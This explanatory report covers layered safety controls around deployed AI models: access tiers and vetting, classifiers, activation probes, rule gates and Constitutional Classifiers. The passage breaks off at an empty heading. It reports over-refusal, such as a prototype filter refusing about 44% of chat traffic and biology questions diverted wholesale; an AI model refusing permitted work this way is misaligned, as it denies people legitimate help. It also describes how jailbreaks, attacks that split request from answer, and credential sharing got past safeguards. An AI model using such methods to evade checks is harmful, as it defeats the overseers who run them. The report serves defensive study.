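# Coarse and fine-grained safety controls in deployed AI systems: how each layer works, how it fails, and which combinations last

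## What coarse and fine-grained controls are

Companies that offer artificial intelligence systems to the public surround them with safety controls rather than relying only on the systems' own good behaviour. Some controls stop people from using a system for harm, and others stop the system from taking actions that nobody authorised. Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text piece by piece. Each control that a request or action must pass is a layer, and all the layers around one deployed model make up its safeguard stack.

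A coarse-grained control applies one simple rule to a whole class of users, requests or actions, such as banning an account, blocking certain words or cutting a network connection. A fine-grained control tries to separate harmful from harmless behaviour case by case, often by reading or changing the model's internal state. It matters in practice whether simple controls outside the model, repeated at many points, outlast elaborate ones inside it, because every layer takes computing power and engineering time and frustrates some users.

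### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks a chat service how to find security flaws in a particular company's web server. The person may be an engineer at that company or a thief.

Before the model receives any text, the service checks the user's account and blocks it if it is banned. Every other account has an access tier, which determines which models or capabilities the user can use. Next, an input filter checks the request. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model that labels text as allowed or blocked. If the request passes, it goes to the main model, whose training acts as another layer because its developers have trained it to decline many harmful requests. While the model composes an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers, can flag a problem before any text leaves the server.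 An output filter then checks the answer. Last, the service logs the exchange. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers, notes in its report on safety mitigations that developers can use logs to find patterns that the real-time checks missed.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar stack around the company's Astra model: trained refusals, classifiers on text and on activations, and offline detection of abuse. The company also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests about hacking from accounts it rates as higher risk, so a coarse judgement about the user changes how strict a finer layer is.

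An AI agent, a model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, needs one more kind of layer, a permission check on each action it proposes. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes how an agent takes in the user's instruction along with surrounding material such as emails or web pages, makes a plan, and carries it out through tools that send messages, delete files or buy things. A bad plan does its damage when the tools run, so the check comes before they do. Often the check is a rule gate, a fixed, hand-written rule that allows or blocks the action. In a database example from *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), the model may propose a query, but separate software decides whether the query runs.

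### Granularity and location

People often speak as if coarse controls sat outside the model and fine ones inside it. In fact all four combinations exist.

| Control | Where it acts | How finely it discriminates | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban or access tier | Outside | Coarse | A lookup of the user's status |
| Network isolation | Outside | Coarse | A blocked connection |
| Rule gate on an agent's actions | Outside | Coarse | A hand-written rule |
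| Input or output classifier | Outside | Fine | A second trained model |
| Policy engine that checks intent | Outside | Fine | A comparison of each action with the user's request |
| Activation probe | Inside | Fine | A small formula over activations |
| Refusal training | Inside | Fine | Changes throughout the model |
| Removal of a topic from the training data | Inside | Coarse | A filter on documents before training |

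The last column matters because mechanical simplicity doesn't follow from either of the other two properties. A linear activation probe reads the inside of the model, but it only multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. An output classifier works outside the model and can be very large. Google's ShieldGemma classifiers have between 2 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), according to the Frontier Model Forum. The policy engine in the table is also used in practice. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google's platform for business agents now checks proposed tool calls against the user's intent and a set of plain-language rules before running them.

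A control's location also does not determine how strong it is. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) build software for running internal detectors on live traffic. They compare the layers by where they act and decline to rank them. Activations give evidence earlier than text does, before the service releases any text, but only about behaviour that the model represents internally. An external classifier has its own knowledge and is easy to update, but it works from the text alone and can judge an answer only after the model has written it.

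The Frontier Model Forum instead sorts mitigations into five kinds by what they do. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, but the biology used in weapons work is also used in vaccine research. Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keep to its proper goals, but leaves the underlying capability in place. Detection and intervention covers classifiers, probes, fixed pattern-matching and human review, all of which must trade off catching harm against flagging harmless requests. Access control decides who may use the model and what the model may touch, which somewhat reduces privacy and hinders legitimate research. Support for the wider ecosystem gives governments and others the information and tools to defend themselves, so it falls outside the stack. The first two kinds change the model, access control stays outside it, and detection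 works both inside and outside it.

### Why simple controls might last

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes the best-known case for simplicity in computer security. It sets out eight design principles for computers shared by many people. Levchenko's university lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the relevant pages. At the time, test break-ins at several general-purpose systems had all succeeded, and nobody had a complete method for building a large system without flaws. Four of the principles are directly relevant to AI controls.

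Economy of mechanism is the principle that a design should be as small and simple as possible, because engineers can closely inspect only small designs. Close inspection is the only way to find a flaw that opens an unwanted path, since normal users never try that path and so never expose the flaw. An engineer can read a twenty-line rule gate from end to end, but nobody can inspect a classifier with several billion parameters that way. A probe falls in between because its own formula is short, but the activations that feed it come from a model too large to inspect.

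Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses unless a rule grants permission. If a list of permitted things omits something it should include, the system refuses a legitimate user, who complains, so the mistake is soon found. An omission from a list of forbidden things lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. An agent that may contact only five named websites fails safely, whereas a filter that searches for harmful text usually fails unsafely.

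Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends the idea to every step of an agent's reasoning loop. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much depends on complete mediation. Model servers process many users' requests together in shared batches. When the researchers removed the bookkeeping that ties each piece of evidence to its own request, but left the detection policy unchanged, the server released 878 responses it otherwise withheld. The requests came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful test requests.

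The last of the four, least privilege, gives every program and user only the permissions that the job requires. This limits the damage from any error and shortens the list of programs to audit when something goes wrong. For agents, another advantage is that it does not depend on recognising an attack. If an agent has no permission to move money, a corrupted plan to move money fails whether or not any classifier flags it.

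Some experimental evidence supports this. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on keeping a model from disclosing a secret, found that every defence that relied on the model broke under extended testing, while a fixed filter that scanned answers for the secret leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The paper recommends a commercial tool by name, so its numbers call for some caution. Its explanation, that the filter had a finite, well-defined thing to look for, is more useful than the perfect score. Unlike help with a cyberattack, a password is an exact string of characters. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly prefer deterministic controls, which always return the same verdict on the same input, wherever engineers can state the security property outside the model.

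The claim that outer controls should be "replicated" needs some care, because an operator can add layers in two ways. One is to run the same check at several points, such as a classifier on the user's message, on each document that an agent fetches and on the final answer. This serves complete mediation, since harmful text that arrives by an unexpected route is still checked. It does little about blind spots, because a classifier that misses something at the first point will probably miss it again at the third. The other way is to combine unlike checks, such as an account lookup, a classifier and a network rule. That comes closer to another of the eight principles, separation of privilege, under which a lock needs two keys held by different people so that no single deception opens it. How much protection unlike checks add depends on whether they fail on different cases. *The Attack and Defense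 Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that one mechanism may inadvertently weaken another.

### Why blunt rules may not be enough

Díaz and colleagues object that restrictions in ordinary software ignore context and can rule out much of the work that makes a versatile agent useful. They do not want to rely on the model's judgement alone either, because attackers can still manipulate the model, so they argue for using both kinds of control together.

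*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to post a comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, but nobody could have written this agent's list before the user typed the request. A fixed rule must therefore be loose enough to cover both tasks, or it will block one of them.

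The same paper explains that a learned monitor is not an easy replacement because, even if it correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can look for the 1% of attempts it wrongly allows.

Analyzing the text more finely does not always help. The engineer and the thief who ask about the web server may type the same sentence, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. An access tier is a coarse control, but it can take into account who is asking.

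### Misses and false alarms

A control's miss rate is the share of harmful requests or actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags.

If a service receives 100,000 requests in a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier catches 90 harmful requests and misses 10. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about one in twelve of the 1,089 flagged requests is harmful, even though both error rates seem acceptable. The operator can raise the threshold to flag fewer harmless requests, but the classifier will then miss more harmful ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) stresses that a classifier's scores must match how often harm occurs, or the chosen threshold will not produce the false positive rate the operator intended.

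Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off on a small open model. A probe-based policy cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 39.4% to 3.3% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.8% to 3.1%. The harmless requests came from XSTest, where they are deliberately worded to resemble dangerous ones, so the refusal rate on everyday traffic might well be lower.

### Four tests of lasting

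A control that is effective at launch can still fail later. Four tests distinguish the ways this can happen.

The first is resistance to an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Good scores on a fixed set of attacks do not establish this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results on standard benchmarks, and they treat adaptive resistance as a separate property of each detector.

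A control must also keep working after a model update. An account ban carries over to a new model unchanged. Probes generally need retraining for each new version, according to the Frontier Model Forum, though this can be quick. A control may therefore meet this requirement but need more work with every release.

A false positive rate that was tolerable in testing can become too high on real traffic if that traffic differs from the data used to develop the control, a problem known as distribution shift. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

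The fourth test is whether operators keep the control switched on. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability covers the human side of this, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies it to AI agents. Speed also matters. A model server kept at least 96% of its normal throughput with Zhang and colleagues' design, but between 17% and 85% with the integrations that other designs require. Few companies would give up most of their capacity for long. An operator can also leave a control on but loosen its threshold as complaints come in, so that it catches less.

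## Controlling who can use a model

Access control relies on information about the account making a request, such as the user's name, their employer, and the account's recent activity. A provider can run nearly all of it without examining the model's internals, and a ban applies however the user words a request.

### From sign-up to suspension

Access control starts with an identity check. An ordinary account may need little more than an email address and a way to pay, but providers ask for proof of identity before they unlock riskier capabilities. *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page on its scheme for security professionals, asks individuals for a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply a legal name, an address and a business registration number.

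The provider then assigns an access tier, which is a label stored with the account, organisation or project. The provider's servers can look up this label when a request arrives. The tier can give access to a specialised model, or relax the safeguards without changing the model. OpenAI does both in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. After approval, an administrator still has to enable the tier, and the standard safeguards apply to any request for which the user has not switched it on.

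A rate limit caps how much an account can do in a given time, which slows anyone trying to harvest answers in bulk. A capability limit rules out some work at every tier. Anthropic, for example, forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data even for its most trusted testers. Its higher tiers also cap how many people can have access. If an organisation exceeds its cap on Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit, a fail-safe default of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

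The service also logs each account's exchanges so that a reviewer can reconstruct weeks of activity. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme unless their organisation already has an exemption. This rule excludes most customers who use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

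Reviewers look for changes in an account's behaviour over time and for links between accounts. The Frontier Model Forum mentions logins from unexpected places and suspicious patterns of calls to the API, the interface through which other software uses a model. Depending on what reviewers find, the provider can move the account to a narrower tier, suspend it or ban it. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends giving each application its own access token, with only the privileges it needs. An operator who does this can cancel one misused token without interrupting the organisation's other work.

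### Patterns across many harmless requests

Some misuse cannot be detected from any single request. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a classifier made by prompting a language model can miss a harmful task if the attacker splits it into innocent-looking steps or spreads the steps across accounts.

The best-documented case is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also use distillation to copy abilities it did not develop. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. One typical prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data. No sensible filter would block that prompt, but variations of it arrived tens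 of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, and this pattern was the evidence of distillation.

Much of the evidence that exposed the campaigns was in the account records. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. A filter that checks one exchange at a time, however accurate, has no access to this account evidence.

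The case also shows that access control can be a complex outer layer. A ban is about as coarse as a control can be, but Anthropic built several classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting systems to decide which accounts to act against. These systems can miss accounts or raise false alarms, as any classifier can, and the people running the accounts can adapt to them.

### Permission for dangerous but legitimate work

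Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples to explain why the company's filters struggle to tell beneficial biology from harmful biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter strict enough to stop a weapon maker will probably stop the vaccine maker too, but an access tier can let the vaccine maker through.

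A provider might relax its filters for people it has vetted because nearly all flags on their requests would be false alarms. In the earlier example of a classifier with a false positive rate of 1%, about one flag in twelve was correct. Suppose vetting works so well that only one request in 100,000 from approved users is harmful. The classifier would still raise about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 requests and catch at most one harmful request, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. For security professionals, the false positive rate would be higher than 1%, because their honest work resembles attacks.

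This scheme relies on approved accounts staying with the people the provider approved. Someone who takes over one of these accounts gets its looser safeguards without the provider's approval.

### Vetted access for security work

Anthropic and OpenAI both run tiered programmes for cybersecurity. The table lists the tiers as each company describes them. A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. The professional name for this work is penetration testing.

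| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Adjusted cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models; no default cap on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | The same models with safeguards set for offensive testing; up to 75 users |
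| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The same models with safeguards set for the highest-risk testing; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Secure code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Fewer refusals on some models; generally standard safeguards on the newest |
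| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Fewer refusals on the newest models too, and access to specialised cyber models |

Higher tiers have stricter checks. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm in a public registry and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile.

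For security practices, though, the company relies on applicants' own statements. Organisations applying for the upper two tiers attest that they run background checks, control outbound network traffic and use phishing-resistant logins.

OpenAI's programme has grown stricter. It launched in February 2026 with automated identity verification, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals now go through a government ID check and bank-style know-your-customer checks, and also need a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI can withdraw approval from anyone who turns off the extra account security.

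Looking up a user's tier is simple, but unlike a ban, a tier system requires someone to decide at each release what each tier should allow. A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards until the organisation has Red approval. OpenAI grants access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, only with a further approval on top of Red.

### Vetted access for biology

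Biology programmes put more weight on the institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* opens the company's mainline models to vetted organisations. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the proposed research must fit the institution's mission. Permitted uses include vaccine development, diagnostics and public-health work. The terms also list controls against insider threats: channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for watching for such threats. The organisation must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

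A second route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and uses an older model with stricter monitoring. The Research tier covers frontier work and includes the newest model, which only some approved organisations can use so far. Businesses apply under an existing agreement, and American university labs apply through an academic plan. One lab's approval does not cover the rest of its university.

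Developers can relax safeguards for selected users and still block some requests. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, models give selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) but still refuse anything associated with weapons.

Anthropic moved later on biology. For a time, it limited biologists and chemists to its Opus-class models while it worked with the US government on a programme for its more capable Mythos class. It enrolled a first group of participants in that programme, and has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers life-science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

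### Documented failures

Little is known about how well these controls work. The two companies' programme pages include no figures for applicants rejected, approved users later suspended, or impostors who get through. The Frontier Model Forum discusses access control at length but gives no effectiveness figures, so there is no miss rate to compare with a classifier's. The documented failures show what can go wrong but not how often.

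#### Stolen and shared credentials

Much of the current security work is meant to guard against stolen credentials. A thief who copies an API key, the password that one program uses to reach another, can act as its owner until somebody cancels it. Anthropic therefore makes organisations in its programme replace these keys at least every seven days, and plans to end their use in the lowest tier from 15 December 2026. OpenAI requires individuals to use physical keys, which hold a login secret that nobody can copy or sync to another device. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen API key is of little use elsewhere.

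These measures are less effective when someone with legitimate access shares it. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because it feared the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group relied partly on the credentials of a member who was an Anthropic contractor. The group gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model.

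The evidence that the group gained access is fairly strong. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating the report and said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. The known consequences were mild, since the group built simple websites and reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks. But a restriction meant to limit a dangerous model to chosen partners failed within a day, through a person who already had legitimate credentials.

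#### Contractors with too much access

The Decoder reported that the same group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the contractor's environment probably gave more access than the job required, which least privilege is supposed to prevent. A hardware key would not have helped with that, but narrower permissions or an expiry date on each permission would have limited what the group could reach.

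This kind of failure may never trigger a provider's checks on its customers. A contractor has usually passed a background check or signed a contract with a supplier, and the provider may know little about how that supplier manages its staff. OpenAI's biology terms require customers to have insider-risk controls, but OpenAI still depends on customers to carry them out.

#### Fraudulent accounts

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges in the three distillation campaigns. Over 13 million of the exchanges came from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. The campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy but honest customer could easily reach. A cap on each account would have had to be very tight to stop them, so it would also have slowed many paying users.

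The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Just Security also reports that three leading American developers disclosed extraction campaigns that month, and that OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. The claims are somewhat more credible because several companies made similar ones, but outsiders can't inspect the records behind them.

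Cheap accounts also make bans a weaker punishment. When Anthropic banned one account in these networks, another took its place. Model releases did not stop the networks either. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The cost of each new identity is what slows the attacker. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most.

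#### Resellers

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The accused laboratories got access through proxy services, businesses that hold many accounts and sell access to them. Anthropic reports that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

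When an account holder resells access, the provider may have checked the account holder, but somebody else writes the prompts. The account's history then mixes many people's work and is hard to interpret. OpenAI bans resale, proxying and any use by third parties throughout Daybreak. The ban gives the company grounds to cut off violators but does not help it find them. Both companies also restrict ordinary products built on vetted access, because a firm that sells a security tool to its customers would be giving them some of its permissions without their having passed any check.

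#### Attributes that the provider cannot verify

An identity document shows who someone is but is little evidence of what they intend. Other attributes can be checked in principle, but the provider may never have collected them. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, and that the company complied by disabling both for all customers. A provider that hasn't recorded its users' nationality cannot apply such a rule only to foreign nationals.

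Verification can also go wrong on the provider's side. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the people affected. The company apologised and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI does not say how many people lost access or how long the fault lasted.

### Whether admission makes later use safe

Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a vendor's decision to admit a company does not show that the company is ready to use the technology. Approval reflects what the provider believed at the time. Later, an employee may leave with a grudge, a tester may aim the model at the wrong network by mistake, or the company may change owners.

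Users approved for these programmes still face some blocks and refusals, and they remain subject to monitoring. Anthropic's cyber tiers leave its biology safeguards fully in place, so a penetration tester gets no extra help with pathogens. In the tiers that cap the number of users, only members of the team named in the application may join. If individuals lose access over their account security, OpenAI makes them verify their identity again.

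All of this depends on someone monitoring use and being able to recognise misuse from what they see. A red team with permission to attack a bank's systems will produce logs full of attacks, so misuse becomes harder to spot as a tier better supports this kind of legitimate work. To judge whether a particular attack was authorised, a reviewer needs to know the agreed scope of the test, which is normally set out in a contract between the tester and the bank. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it is again relying on the customer's word.

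A provider can avoid part of the problem by not giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. In Anthropic's Claude Security product, the customer chooses code to scan and receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes, while the model works in the background on that task alone. This protection depends much less on the user's character, because the user has no prompt in which to ask for an attack. However, the list of unpatched flaws would still be valuable to anyone who stole it.

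### The people left outside

Vetting can exclude people who have done nothing wrong, sometimes because of where they work. Independent researchers, however skilled, can apply only for the lowest of Anthropic's three cyber tiers, and OpenAI does not take individual applications for Daybreak Red. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists further reasons for refusal, including the legal environment an organisation works in, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and having mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

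Applicants also have to wait for a decision. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest cyber tier within two days. For Red Team Access it aims for two weeks, although high demand has made those answers slower, and it sets no target for the highest tier. Applicants give up some privacy as well, since they hand over identity documents and in most cases have to let the provider keep their conversations.

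These restrictions have been hardest on biologists. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, it deliberately diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic reports that retraining the classifier in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. The better filter helped patients, students and clinicians without requiring any vetting, but professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. OpenAI also admits that its standard safeguards create high friction for some researchers doing beneficial work. Neither company has quantified the research that its restrictions delayed or prevented.

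## Filters on what goes in and what comes out

Providers vet only a small share of their users. To stop dangerous exchanges with everyone else, they have to rely mainly on the text itself, which they check with input and output filters.

### From word lists to trained classifiers

The simplest text filter is a list of forbidden words. It takes almost no compute and works well for exact strings such as passwords, but dangerous requests have no fixed wording. A list that includes "ricin" blocks a student who asks about a famous poisoning case, yet it allows a dangerous request that uses none of the listed words.

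Developers therefore turned to classifiers that learn from labelled examples. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering in specialised fields, describes several of the older ones. Detoxify, from 2020, was trained on large collections of toxic comments and scores text for insults, threats and obscenity. Jigsaw's Perspective API offers similar scores as an online service. OpenAI's Moderation API sorts text into policy categories such as hate and violence, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety adds a severity level. A filter for toxic language is of little use against a polite question about nerve gas, which contains no insult or obscenity. Many newer filters are themselves language models, and their sizes vary widely. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of commercial and open filters, includes a Meta classifier with 22 million parameters and an OpenAI model with 120 billion.

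A language model does not always outperform a classifier that only counts words. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* compared a classifier that sees only word and word-pair frequencies with small language models that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower task. On harmful requests from a collection that neither kind had seen in training, with false positives held at 1%, the word-frequency classifier caught 11% and a language model called RoBERTa caught 44%. On a set whose harmless prompts deliberately contained suspicious wording, the word-frequency classifier caught 23% and RoBERTa 11%, although another language model, DeBERTa, averaged 35%.

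On that second set, adding hand-written flags for typical attack phrases to the word-frequency classifier cut its detection rate from 54% to 5%, with false positives limited to 5%. The flags also fired on harmless prompts, so staying within that limit required a threshold so high that the classifier missed almost every real attack.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks work on some questions and fail on others. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. This makes it much more dangerous, because a non-expert who wants to build a weapon needs detailed, reliable answers to a long series of questions.

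Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company built them.

The developers begin with a constitution, a set of plain-language rules listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The chemical weapons version permits explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines but forbids acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifier refuses too many harmless requests.

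A language model with no refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. This gives the developers a large body of labelled text without having to collect real attacks. They expand it by translating and paraphrasing the examples, applying known jailbreaks to them, and having another model invent new attacks. They also add ordinary harmless text gathered by contractors, which helps keep false positives down.

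Next, the developers fine-tune one language model on this material as an input classifier and another as an output classifier. The input classifier scores the whole request at once. Scoring the output is harder because users expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the server stops the answer.

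One high score is enough to end an answer, and later low scores cannot undo it, so the decision depends on the highest score so far, or running maximum. To prepare the classifier for this rule, the developers first train it on its score at every token separately, which keeps training stable. They then gradually shift the emphasis to the running maximum, which matches how the server uses the scores but is harder to learn from because only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal.

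Finally, the developers chose thresholds for the two classifiers by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules in the classifier's constitution, generate new examples and retrain. Inspecting the classifier is harder, because anyone can read the constitution but can't tell from it which attacks the trained classifier will miss.

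### The first system

The 2025 paper describes two versions of the system. People spent thousands of hours attacking the first, but it was too strict to sell. The second was practical, but its main results come from automated tests.

To test the strict prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded model, told them how the system was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending more than 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions and submitting 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. When graders required full detail, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even across all their own reports.

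The paper uses this last result to estimate the effect on a real attacker. If someone needs detailed answers about ten successive steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation is only an illustration because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but it shows why a filter that leaks some answers may still stop a long project.

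The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the practical version, the developers switched to smaller classifiers, wrote many more rules about permitted content and reset the thresholds. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, so the estimate is fairly imprecise. The refusal rate rose more for questions about chemistry.

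Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards and found that each filter added some protection. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only refusal training, 2% against one that also had an input classifier, and 0.5% against one with both input and output classifiers.

One report in the bounty programme at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the text, but the surrounding software kept releasing it for a short time afterwards. The paper counts no universal jailbreak against the classifiers themselves, but Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation did find one.

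### What separate filters could not see

Further attacks on the first design exposed a more basic problem. The input filter judged each request before there was an answer, and the output filter judged each answer without seeing the request. "Two hours, on a low heat" might be part of a stew recipe or of harmful instructions, and only the request shows which. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks in which the request and the answer each looked acceptable to their own filter but were harmful together.

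Running either check twice would not have solved this, because a second copy of the output filter also would not have had access to the request.

These attacks also made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but under two of the attacks its score fell to 49% and 32.3%. Someone who gets past the filters this way therefore gets noticeably worse scientific advice. The loss varied a lot between attacks, however, and the researchers warn that attackers could probably find new ones that reduce the model's abilities less.

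### Reading both sides of the conversation

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first scores the request alone, then scores each new batch of tokens together with the request as the model writes. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when the developers also gave it the answer. It used about 50% more compute than the two separate filters because a larger model now had to process all the output.

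To compare designs, Cunningham and colleagues again had red teamers attack them, this time to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the eight answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against separate filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the attacks on the exchange classifier worked on all eight and took 100 hours to find.

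At the old design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding two could easily be luck. The classifier now has the context it lacked, and that is at least as persuasive a reason to expect an improvement as these counts.

### What a cascade costs

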